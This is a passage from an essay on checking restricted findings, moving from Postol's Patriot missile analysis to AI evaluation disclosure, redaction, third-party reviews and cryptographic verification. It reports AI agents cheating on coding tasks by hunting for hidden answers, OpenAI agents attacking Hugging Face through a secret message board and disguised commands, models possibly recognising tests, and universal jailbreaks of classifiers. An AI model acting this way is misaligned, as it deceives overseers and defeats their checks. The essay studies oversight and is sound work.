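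Representative John Conyers raised the matter at a hearing on 18 March. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Government Secrecy Hearing*, defense officials maintained that parts of the article contained secrets but didn't specify which parts. An author can't easily rebut that claim without knowing which passages to trace to public sources.

The Pentagon dropped the investigation about a week later, saying it couldn't determine whether the article came from classified information or from Postol's own knowledge of physics. Science's *More controversy over Patriot missile critic* (1992) reported that by 3 April officials had removed the "secret" classification they had applied after publication. An Army spokesman said that nobody had called Postol "completely blameless". Postol could give a public source for each figure, but he couldn't prove that the briefings hadn't influenced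 where he looked.

### What the news cameras recorded

Postol soon found better evidence in news crews' footage of many of the engagements, which he presented to Conyers's committee on 7 April. *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (Postol, 1992) reported roughly 25 clear misses over Saudi Arabia and one apparent hit, which might have struck a piece of fuel tank.

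He also calculated how unlikely this result would be if the Army was right. The Army had fired about three Patriots at each Scud. If each had an independent chance *p* of hitting, the chance that at least one would hit was 1 − (1 − *p*)³. To reach the 80% success rate that the Army and Raytheon claimed for Saudi Arabia, *p* had to be about 0.42. With that value of *p*, the odds against seeing 25 misses and one hit were more than 60,000 to 1. If the success rate was 40%, the odds were still 17 to 1.

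These odds were probably too extreme. Postol assumed that the filmed engagements were a random sample, but cloud cover and camera positions determined what the crews could film. He also assumed that interceptors failed independently, although his own tapes suggested that Patriots sometimes chased debris. If three chased the same piece, all three would miss.

Postol and his MIT colleague George Lewis developed a method that avoided both assumptions. Television cameras recorded thirty frames a second. At the height of a typical interception, a Scud's warhead moved about 70 metres between frames, while a Patriot's pellets were deadly only within about 5 to 10 metres. Critics were therefore correct that the tapes couldn't measure a near miss, so Postol and Lewis looked for misses so large that the movement between frames didn't matter.

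They used the warhead's own movement as a ruler. In the first frame that showed a Patriot exploding, they measured the gap between the warhead and the centre of the fireball, and divided it by the distance the warhead appeared to move in one frame. Call the result *N*, and the true distance per frame *J*. The Patriot might have exploded at any moment since the previous frame, so the warhead's movement could account for up to one *J* of the gap. Along the warhead's path, then:

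true miss distance ≥ (*N* − 1) × *J*

Postol and Lewis called an attempt a clear miss only if *N* was at least 3. With *J* at 70 metres, this meant the Patriot had missed by at least 140 metres. An oblique camera angle would make the gap and the warhead's movement look smaller by the same proportion, so it wouldn't change *N*.

They could apply this test to 32 attempts against 17 Scuds. Twenty-four were clear misses, and in the other eight the fireball hid the warhead. To judge whether those eight had succeeded, they looked for a fast object leaving the fireball on the same path, a flash on the ground a few seconds later, or reports of serious damage. For another 12 Scuds, the tapes didn't show the missile and the explosion together, so they relied mostly on ground flashes and damage reports.

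Postol and Lewis scored 28 of the 29 engagements as failures and found no evidence that a Patriot had destroyed any warhead. They left the other one open because the Scud might have landed outside the area the Patriots were defending. Two of the Scuds in the sample may have been duplicates, so it covered 61% to 66% of the 44 Scuds.

### The unclassified panel

The American Physical Society's panel began work in 1993 and used no classified information. It could do so because the congressional hearings were public and congressional researchers with access to the Army's data had published unclassified reviews. The Army had also never claimed it needed a closed session to explain its results. Sullivan and colleagues checked the method and compared its results with the Army's totals, but didn't measure the tapes again.

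The Army's 59% success rate meant 26 successes and 18 failures. Postol and Lewis had counted 28 failures in only part of the same group. The two sets of scores could not both be right, even if every unfilmed engagement was a success, and the panel called this an "absolute contradiction".

The Army's secret evidence was surprisingly weak. Most Patriot units had carried no recorders, apparently because the Army feared they would cause malfunctions. In Saudi Arabia, one engineer had inspected about a third of the impact sites, sometimes weeks later, when people had already filled in the craters. Congress's auditors found strong evidence for only about four of the eleven kills in which the Army had the most confidence. They also quoted the Patriot programme's chief engineer, who admitted that the system could record a kill even when a Patriot exploded much too far from its target to do any harm.

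The physicist Peter Zimmerman had objected from the start. He argued that the cameras were so slow that the fireball would often appear behind the warhead even after a successful interception. The panel agreed, but this effect should put the fireball less than one frame's movement behind, and a clear miss required a gap of three frames' movement. Zimmerman had also estimated miss distances by assuming that the fireballs on the tapes were about nine metres wide. He accepted that they were far larger and withdrew that analysis at the panel's meeting in May 1993. He continued to argue that a flash on the ground didn't prove that a warhead had exploded.

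That objection was more serious, and he developed it with two Raytheon engineers. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), in *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, complained that Postol and Lewis had made success almost impossible, since a Patriot could disable a warhead without breaking it up. They sorted the 29 engagements by what they considered the strongest evidence of failure:

| Strongest evidence of failure | Engagements | Reply from Stein and colleagues |
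|---|---|---|
| Serious damage on the ground | 8 | Accepted as failures |
| Only clear misses | 4 | The method oversimplified the angles at which the missiles met, and debris from two of these Scuds showed Patriot damage |
| A bright object left the fireball on the same path | 3 | A disabled warhead could do this too |
| A flash on the ground | 12 | Unburnt fuel or the force of the impact could cause a flash |
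| Other reasons | 2 | The reasoning was unsound |

The panel had argued that nearly every warhead that reached the ground must have exploded, because the Army had reported only four duds. Stein and colleagues replied that the Army used "dud" only for warheads it had recovered fairly intact, and that others had also failed to explode. If so, the panel loses one of its main arguments about the flashes. The panel's figures still favour an explosion where the warhead had broken away from the missile, because a detached warhead would hit the ground with about 74 million joules of energy, while its explosive would release about 1,100 million.

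The strict contradiction depends on the flashes. Eight engagements ended in serious damage, and the panel's lists show six more in which every filmed Patriot clearly missed. That makes 14 failures, fewer than the Army's 18. A reader who rejected every flash would still find the Army's success rate doubtful, but it would no longer be arithmetically impossible.

Other evidence supported the critics. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, and Dan Shomron, its military chief, said in 1993 that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. But one panel member, O'Dean Judd, doubted that the bright object on the tapes was always the warhead, and thought a full answer might require information that wasn't public. Postol and Lewis had shown that the official figure was probably far too high, but the Army still hadn't released its score for each Scud. In March 1994, the American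 Physical Society offered to compare the tapes with the classified data, and the Pentagon declined.

### The letter of 2000

In the spring of 2000, Postol criticised a newer system in two ways. The Pentagon was developing a national missile defence that would destroy warheads in space. *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), which Postol wrote with ten other scientists, argued that an attacker could defeat such a system with simple decoys. With no air to slow it down, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Anyone with a physics degree could check this, and it would hold whatever the classified test results showed.

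Postol also sent a letter to the White House on 11 May. According to the Arms Control Association, he alleged that the military and its contractors had manipulated flight test data to hide that their interceptor couldn't tell warheads from decoys, and he asked for an independent review. At a press briefing a week later, the Department of Defense (2000) responded that he was writing about a single test from several years earlier.

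This time Postol had relied on inside documents from Nira Schwartz, a former employee of the contractor TRW who was suing the company over its claims about the technology. The main document had "Unclassified Draft" written all over it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile-Defense System Critic Says He's a Target*. But it was a censored copy of a classified report. The General Accounting Office's *DOD Security Classification* (2001) found that a Pentagon investigator had crossed out the secrets himself and never sent the pages to the missile defence office for the required check. When that office saw Postol's letter, it decided that he had repeated classified information and classified the letter too.

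On 21 June, three security agents came to Postol's office and asked him to read a classified letter about the problem. He refused because his clearance would have obliged him to protect whatever the letter contained, and he believed this would stop him from criticising the system in public. Because he hadn't read it, he could still say that he had never learned the secret from the government.

The auditors concluded that the Pentagon had followed its rules. Defense officials told them that information doesn't stop being classified when someone releases it by mistake. Postol had also rechecked his documents in mid-May and realised that such a mistake might have happened. The marking on the report showed that he had acted in good faith, but it didn't give him permission to use the report.

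The dispute then became almost impossible to settle in public. The report circulated on the internet for at least a year, but experts with clearances couldn't discuss it. The general in charge of missile defence complained to Congress that secrecy also kept him from answering his critics, as the Arms Control Association reported. The FBI cleared TRW of fraud. In 2001, the Pentagon classified another of Postol's letters and asked MIT to confiscate the report from him. MIT's president didn't confiscate it, and publicly defended Postol's right to criticise the programme. Experts and officials could discuss *Countermeasures* without these restrictions.

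### When reconstruction works

To rebuild a finding, an author needs public evidence that the owner of the restricted data doesn't control. Postol had films of the sky over Riyadh and Tel Aviv, and Parnas had the system's stated purpose. Without such evidence, the author can offer only an opinion, even if it matches what insiders know.

A researcher can test her argument by crossing out every sentence that depends on restricted data. If the conclusion still follows from what remains, she has rebuilt the argument from public evidence. Parnas's essays pass this test easily. Postol's 2000 letter fails it because his accusation that officials had hidden a bad result depended on restricted documents.

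She also has to show where each fact came from, ideally in a file that lists a public source for every figure. Even a complete file doesn't guarantee permission to publish, as the case against *The Progressive* showed, and it doesn't protect her job. Raytheon, which made the Patriot, couldn't dismiss Postol because he worked for a university.

### Rerunning an AI evaluation in the open

Once a company releases a model, the scientist or anyone else can test it again. Suppose she found, using restricted data, that the model cheats on programming tasks by looking for hidden answers, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester could write new tasks, leave an answer file where the model could find it, and publish every prompt and result. The test wouldn't require the original transcripts, and readers could repeat it.

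Her forty transcripts would be harder to replace. The public version of a model usually has safeguards that the company may have switched off for its own tests, so it might refuse to discuss the laboratory step, and the company might suspend her account for asking. She would also have to use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous step. Like the Patriot tapes, an open test gives evidence in only one direction. If the model helps despite its safeguards, it can almost certainly help without them, but if it refuses, she learns little about what it could do with them switched off.

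She should record the exact model version and the date, because companies update and withdraw models. This matters less with an open-weight model, because testers can keep their own copy. But a finding about an open-weight model doesn't automatically apply to the one her company sells.

Researchers can also build an open analogue of the restricted test by writing new tasks from textbooks and published papers, measuring how well people do without the model, and releasing the scoring rule. They might withhold a few items, as *ABC-Bench* did with one hazardous prompt. However, developers may train later models on the published tasks, even by accident, and a high score could then reflect memorization. An open analogue is also a bad idea for nuclear weapons, because a correct answer key could itself be Restricted Data.

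The scientist shouldn't write the analogue from memory. Trade secret law can forbid using a secret as well as disclosing it, and many confidentiality agreements do the same. If she changes the names and numbers in her company's tasks, the company can argue that she copied them. If she still works there, it may also own whatever she produces on the subject, even at home.

She could give the question to outsiders instead. Software companies developed a careful version of this in the 1980s to build IBM-compatible computers without copying IBM's code. One team studied the original code and described what it did. A second team, which had never seen the code, wrote a new program from the description. Lawyers checked what passed between the teams, because the description could itself contain something protected.

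When an AI evaluator suggests a research question to outsiders, the question itself can disclose her restricted finding. Asking whether current models can help beginners with laboratory work reveals almost nothing, but asking whether anyone has tried a particular model on a particular step reveals nearly the whole finding and might show an attacker where to look. She can safely suggest the broad question, though outsiders may then spend months testing the wrong things. They should also consider Postol's refusal before accepting a confidential briefing from the company. The briefing might improve their experiment, but they could no longer show that they had designed it independently.

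### Unreleased models and the choice of test

None of these methods works on a model the company hasn't released. Television cameras filmed the Scuds falling, but an unreleased model may leave no trace outside the company's computers. Outsiders can test its predecessor or a competitor's model and extrapolate, but the company can answer that the new model is different, and only insiders can tell whether that's true. By the time outsiders can test the model itself, the company has already decided to release it.

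Before release, she can still make an argument like Parnas's. If the company has published its testing plan, she could explain why passing those tests wouldn't justify confidence in any model, perhaps because they are too short or the testers aren't skilled enough. Her argument might persuade the company or a regulator to demand better tests, but they wouldn't learn from it that this model had already helped someone through a dangerous step.

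Leaving the company doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a published list contains 200 laboratory steps, and a newly released model gives dangerous help with four of them. An outsider who picks 20 steps at random has about a two in three chance of missing all four. A former employee who remembers one of the four can test it first. Everything in her paper might be public, including the model, the step and the transcript, but she would have used confidential knowledge to choose the experiment. Her old employer could sue over that use, and former colleagues might recognise what she was referring to.

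Her choice could also mislead readers. If they assume she picked the step at random, they will think the model is dangerous far more often than it is. She could test all 200 steps and publish every result, or let someone who has never worked at the company choose the sample. Testing all 200 would cost ten times as much as testing 20, but she wouldn't have to explain why she picked that step.

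## Publishing the finding while withholding the data

Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, so the scientist may do better to persuade her company to publish her finding with some of the evidence. The company could publish totals, black out the dangerous passages, let an outsider read everything, or provide cryptographic evidence about files it keeps secret. Readers would have to take something on trust with any of these options, but what they must trust varies a lot.

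### Totals and the subtraction problem

Suppose the company agrees to repeat her test on a larger scale. The model makes 120 runs at restricted laboratory problems and succeeds in 24 of them, or 20%. Another 120 runs might go slightly better or worse, so she adds a 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range in which the true success rate plausibly lies. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the interval is:

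[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 24 successes in 120 runs, this gives about 14% to 28%.

Readers now know roughly how often the model succeeds, but they haven't seen any of the problems or answers. They have to trust that the problems were relevant, that the company scored the answers fairly, and that it didn't leave out a batch with more alarming results.

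Suppose that 20 of the runs concerned a pathogen the company doesn't want to discuss. The scientist leaves that category out of her table and adds a row for all the other runs, with 22 successes in 100. Anyone can subtract that row from the total and find that the model succeeded in 2 of the 20 omitted runs.

A 10% success rate can still be dangerous, because someone who can keep trying doesn't need a reliable model. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, twenty attempts have about an 88% chance of producing at least one success, though the person would still have to recognise it. The sample is also so small that the Wilson interval for 2 successes in 20 attempts runs from about 3% to 30%, so the true rate could be considerably higher than the one in the table.

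A reviewer may refuse a table that looks harmless because it could reveal restricted data when combined with other published figures. She has to compare it with everything already public, including other organisations' work. For example, the company might print "24 of 120" in a system card, and an outside evaluator might print "22 of 100" in a paper six months later. If the second count covers a subset of the same results, subtracting it from the first gives 2 of the remaining 20. Executive Order 13526 similarly lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new.

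A reviewer who refuses to approve a table may be unable to explain why without revealing that a secret category exists, so the author could easily mistake the refusal for obstruction. The author can ask whether a coarser version of the table would be acceptable. A reviewer who is protecting one category can usually agree to some version, but one who wants to suppress the finding will probably object to all of them.

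The safest coarse version is the total alone. If the comparison matters, the scientist could round both percentages to the nearest five points, so that both rows read 20%. But she would undo much of this protection if she still printed the interval of 14% to 28%. A reader who knows there were 120 runs can work out that 24 succeeded, because 23 successes would give 13% to 27% and 25 would give 15% to 29%. The rounded row for the other problems allows 18 to 22 successes, which leaves between two and six in the secret category, so the reader still learns that the model can succeed in that category.

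She would also have to round the interval outwards, to 10–30%. The secret category could then contain anywhere from zero to seven successes. Honest readers lose very little information, because the small sample had already left the true rate uncertain by several percentage points in each direction.

Companies can also delay publishing figures or express them in relative terms. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest that a developer reporting on models it uses internally publish normalised figures for computing power instead of raw ones. They also suggest that it tell auditors and regulators which family a new model belongs to shortly before it tells the public. Delay works well for commercial secrets, which lose value with time, but much less well for a laboratory instruction that will be just as dangerous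 next year.

### The least a reader needs

Readers can't tell what a result such as "20%" means without at least six other details. The scientist can normally provide these without describing any dangerous step.

| Detail | What she could publish | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and whether its safeguards were on | Readers may apply the result to a model that behaves differently |
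| Number and kind of tasks | 120 runs, two at each of 60 practical biology problems | Twenty runs at each of six problems would also make 120, but would cover much less |
| Scoring rule | Two biologists marked each answer, and partial answers counted as failures | A looser rule could turn most failures into successes |
| Effort to draw out the ability | Two weeks of work on prompts, with no extra training | Readers may mistake a lazy test for evidence of safety |
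| Uncertainty | A plausible range of 10% to 30% | Readers may treat a small difference between models as real |
| Who saw the full record | Two named outsiders read all 120 transcripts | Readers can't tell whether anyone independent has checked the claim |

The model version may itself be confidential before launch. The scientist could refer to the model by a codename and give its real name to a regulator, who could later match her warning to the released product. The public would have to wait to learn which model the warning was about.

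The number of tasks also affects the interval. The Wilson formula treats every run as independent, but a model that solves a problem once will often solve it again. With only six problems, the real uncertainty would be wider than 14% to 28%, and a reader who saw only "120 runs" would be overconfident.

### Redacted reports and SB 53

A redacted report gives readers more than a table does because they can follow its reasoning up to the missing passage. But they have to trust that the passage doesn't weaken the conclusion, and that whoever removed it had a good reason and wasn't just avoiding embarrassment.

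California's SB 53 regulates some of these redactions. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a redaction must be "necessary" on one of the permitted grounds, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. The developer must describe and justify the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted original for five years.

If the company removes two sentences that name a laboratory technique, it could comply by noting that it cut a description of a technique to protect public safety. Blacking out the sentences without explanation would normally break the rule, although a company could say less if even a short description would reveal the secret.

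The duty to keep the unredacted original mainly helps an investigator who later suspects a company of hiding bad news. It doesn't give the public a right to read the text, and companies don't need approval before redacting. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that redacts the one result contradicting its conclusion could therefore be violating the law, even if that result contains a trade secret. The law firm ZwillGen warns developers that excessive redaction may undercut their disclosures.

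A developer can also avoid the redaction rule by leaving material out. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, the statute only requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Because summaries leave out detail, the company could omit all 120 transcripts without redacting anything, and it would not have to explain to readers what it left out.

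The public gets even less information about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send summaries of the risks from that use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the statute exempts the summaries from public-records requests. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose the evidence behind their risk management while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The public still relies mostly on trust when companies redact their disclosures.

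### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outside reviewer can reduce that reliance by reading the full version and telling the public whether the missing material matters. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out what could be published about such a review, from nothing to a detailed report with follow-up actions. Even under its "comprehensive" option, the company publishes a summary and shares the detailed results privately.

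Anthropic first tried this with METR in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR received the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of an internal review, sent Anthropic written questions, and interviewed key employees. Anthropic and METR revised their documents several times along the way, so METR influenced the report as well as judging it.

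The next review is more informative because METR explained what it thought of each redaction. Anthropic shared one version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and another on 3 March. METR published its reviews on 12 March, about a month after the first version was shared but only nine days after the second.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR examined five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. For each, METR asked what kind of material was redacted, whether Anthropic's stated reason was right, whether the redaction balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found that one of the four passages redacted as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially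 sensitive. It thought Anthropic could have published some of another passage with little harm. But it judged that none of the five would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

This is about as much reassurance as a reader can get about redacted text without seeing it. But it covers only the five passages, which weren't the most important things METR saw. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and some of the answers changed METR's ratings.

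For example, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence about whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic had used an automated scan to find such tasks. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check and those tasks looked no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded its objection from "significant" to "minor". It dropped another criticism after Anthropic explained why the model had become less likely to refuse safety research. Readers of the review know that this explanation satisfied METR, but not what it was.

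METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published these private answers. A company could therefore do very well in a review of its redactions even if its report omits the evidence that persuaded the reviewer. Readers would be better off if reviewers judged omissions by the same standard as redactions.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but publicly criticised some of the reasoning. It thought the model might have recognised that it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour less convincing. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's abilities was a small survey of its own employees. Outsiders can debate these criticisms without seeing the redacted passages. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks after Anthropic released it without a major incident.

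In May, METR reviewed a section on the risk of AI automating research and development in another Anthropic report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on the non-public evidence from the earlier review, including the five redacted passages and Anthropic's private answers. METR published an original and an updated version, each with an appendix on how they differed. The updated version anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

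Reviews can also come out well after the report. Anthropic issued its next risk report in August 2026, and METR published reviews of two of its sections on 20 October and 5 November.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that "full access" can leave out a lot. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt went to OpenAI's offices to read transcripts of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI originally gave them two days, then invited them back twice for two days each. It didn't pay them for the assessment but gave them about $400,000 worth of free model access for their analysis.

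On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They complained that the selection was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied a larger set, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had used a secret message board. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

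Wijk and colleagues checked whether the larger set was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Some transcripts had parts missing, so they thought they had a little over 90% of the activity itself. Any reviewer who receives a company's selection of records could use the same check if she has a second set of records to compare it with.

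The records weren't entirely reliable either. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised a command it was running. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, but they couldn't rule out having missed something subtler.

The investigators also had far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, even though about 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. The copies made mistakes and tended to describe the attackers too charitably. The investigators acknowledged that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

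OpenAI restricted what the investigators could examine and what they could publish. They couldn't question the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated, and they couldn't search the company's infrastructure themselves. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the attack between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern.

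The investigators had the right to give a general description of the scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty raw quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. At the top of the public report, they stated that OpenAI had made no redactions important to their conclusions except those they had noted.

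That statement is worth copying. It puts the investigators' reputations behind a specific claim about the missing text, though it doesn't reveal the text itself. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe it, they could have said so in the same place.

The investigators also admitted they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. A reader can reasonably believe them and still want some future investigators to have a legal right of entry, so that a company couldn't punish candour by refusing access.

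Six days was also a short time to investigate such an incident. The Decoder reported that METR thought a full investigation, including of the incident's causes in training, could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

### Government testers and security risks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often gets access that the public never gets. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous conversations. The testers found several ways past them, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the results to strengthen the filters. Publishing the jailbreaks before then would have helped attackers, so it made sense to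 give the companies the details.

In May 2024, AISI also published test results for five models without naming them, identifying each only by a colour. Readers learned that some of the models could answer expert-level chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctoral training, but they couldn't tell which company should act on this.

It named the model when it tested OpenAI's o1 with the American institute that December. The institutes called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited. That caveat matters more when a test finds nothing than when it finds a dangerous ability, because a longer test might have found something.

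The full record can leak from any reviewer who receives it. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend logging which files reviewers open, limiting each person's access, and putting the most sensitive documents in a supervised reading room. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and others later probed METR's systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but a company could still cite them as a reason to show reviewers less.

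### Embedded evaluators

Reviewers could see more, and sooner, if they worked inside the company all the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies in September 2026, and Anthropic committed to doing so. The news agency ANI (2026) reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

Shorter visits suggest what such people might do. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also exposed new weaknesses. Three weeks is long enough to try things, notice what fails and try again. The visitors investigating the Hugging Face attack had much less time to do this.

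An embedded evaluator could read the scientist's transcripts before the company decided whether to release the model. But a promise of access doesn't settle what she may tell people outside the company. She would need written terms on who can delete her text, for what reasons and by what date. She would also need the right to say publicly if a deletion had affected her conclusions, as the investigators at OpenAI could, or if the company had ended her access early. Without that last right, the public might never learn that an evaluator had left because of a disagreement.

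An embedded evaluator could also become less independent. After a year of working with the research team, she will understand the models far better than a visitor would, but she may find it harder to write that her colleagues are wrong. Companies and evaluation organisations could rotate staff to limit this, but they would lose some of the knowledge that made embedding useful.

### Committing to a file with a salted hash

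Suppose the scientist worries that somebody will edit the 120 transcripts before any outsider sees them. She can make a hash commitment by publishing a hash of the transcripts now, so that anyone who receives them later can check that they haven't changed.

A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. If someone changes a single comma in the file, the result is a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find two different files that produce the same one. The procedure is:

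1. She puts the transcripts, scores and scoring rule into a single file and stops editing it.
2. She generates a long random number, called a salt, and attaches it to the file.
3. She computes the hash of the file and salt together.
4. She publishes the hash somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or a public timestamping service, and keeps the file and salt secret.
5. Later, she gives the file and the salt to a reviewer, who repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the published hash.

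The salt prevents anyone from finding the score by guessing. Suppose she had committed only to the sentence "The model succeeded in 24 of 120 runs." Anyone who guessed the wording could hash it with each of the 121 possible scores and see which hash matched. With a long random salt attached, they would also have to guess the salt, which is infeasible.

A matching hash proves that this exact file existed by the date of publication and hasn't changed since, but not that anything in it is true. She could have invented all 120 transcripts the night before she published the hash. She could also have prepared one file of evidence that the model was dangerous and another that it was safe, published both hashes, and later revealed whichever file suited her. A careful reviewer would ask for every hash she had published and expect her to reveal the file behind each one.

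She can make the commitment more flexible by giving each transcript its own salt and hash, then hashing the list of 120 results. If she later reveals one harmless transcript, its salt and the list, readers can confirm that it belonged to the original set. They learn nothing about the other 119 except that they existed. But she chose which transcript to reveal, so it may not be typical. She could instead use a public lottery draw to choose it, provided the company agreed beforehand to release whichever safe-to-read transcript came up.

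Ideally, the company or an outside evaluator should make the commitment. The hash reveals none of the text, but an employee who copies the transcripts home so that she can later prove they match the hash may be breaking her contract or even the law. If the company keeps the only copy, the hash will show whether someone has altered it but can't restore it if someone deletes it.

Companies could combine this with the redaction rule in California's SB 53. A developer that published a hash of the unredacted text on the first day could later prove to an investigator that it had kept the same text. The law doesn't require publishing a hash, but doing so would take almost no effort.

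### Tests in secure hardware

A hash shows that a score sheet hasn't changed, but not that the scores came from a real model. Secure hardware can help. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, whose contents even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program running inside. The signature relies on a secret key the manufacturer built into the chip.

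A secure enclave could settle a dispute between a developer that won't hand over its model and an evaluator who won't hand over her questions. They first agree on a testing program whose code both can inspect. The program starts in the enclave, and each side checks the attestation to confirm that it's the agreed version. The developer then sends in its encrypted model and the evaluator her encrypted questions. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test, and releases only the total score and a signed statement of which model, questions and program produced it.

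The public would see "24 of 120" and a set of hashes. The evaluator would never have the model, and the developer would never see the questions. Readers would no longer have to trust either of them to report the total honestly, but they would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the testing program and the choice of questions.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of this kind in *Attestable Audits* and used it to run typical benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. Their result shows that the idea works on a fairly small model, but not that a company could run a month of tests with laboratory tools and human experts this way.

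Speed need not be a serious obstacle. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured how much the protected mode slowed the specialised chips that run language models. The slowdown was below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. If the 120 runs normally took ten hours, a 7% penalty would add about 42 minutes.

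Security is a bigger worry. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from its protected areas. With the right key, an attacker could forge an attestation. AI developers often control the buildings where their models run, so a sceptical reader might want the test run on a neutral party's machine. The developer would then have to send its most valuable secret, the model's weights, in encrypted form to a building it doesn't control.

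### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model, much like the salted hash. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed model gave a particular output for a particular input. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the model's internal numbers. In principle, the evaluator's questions and the model's answers could also stay hidden, with only the final score public.

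South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed using such proofs for evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A customer could then check that the model answering her questions was the one that received the published score. Without this check, a company could test a cautious model and sell a different one.

The proofs are short but slow to produce. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove one complete calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) in under 15 minutes. The proof was under 200 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph. At that speed, proving the scientist's 120 runs could take up to 30 hours even if each run needed only one such calculation. An AI agent that works on a problem for hours needs a great many calculations, and the leading companies' models are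 probably far larger.

So a developer might prove a few short answers today but would struggle to prove a whole agent evaluation. Enclaves are much more practical for now, and a developer could use the slower proofs on only a small random sample of the runs.

Biologists also have to judge whether each answer in the scientist's test would work in a laboratory. A proof could show that the model wrote all 120 answers and that the company added up the marks correctly, but not that the biologists had marked the answers correctly. It therefore wouldn't resolve her managers' main objection, which was always that she had misjudged what the transcripts meant.

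## Reporting classified evidence to people cleared to receive it

Another expert who reads the transcripts might be able to settle what they mean, which cryptography can't do. If some of the transcripts are classified, very few people are allowed to read them, and the scientist's legal position depends on whom she shows them to. Suppose she now works for a US government agency that tests AI models, and she has classified evidence that one is dangerous. She can give it to the agency's inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct there, and her managers aren't allowed to punish her for doing so. If she gives it to a newspaper, she loses that protection and could go to prison, however serious the danger is.

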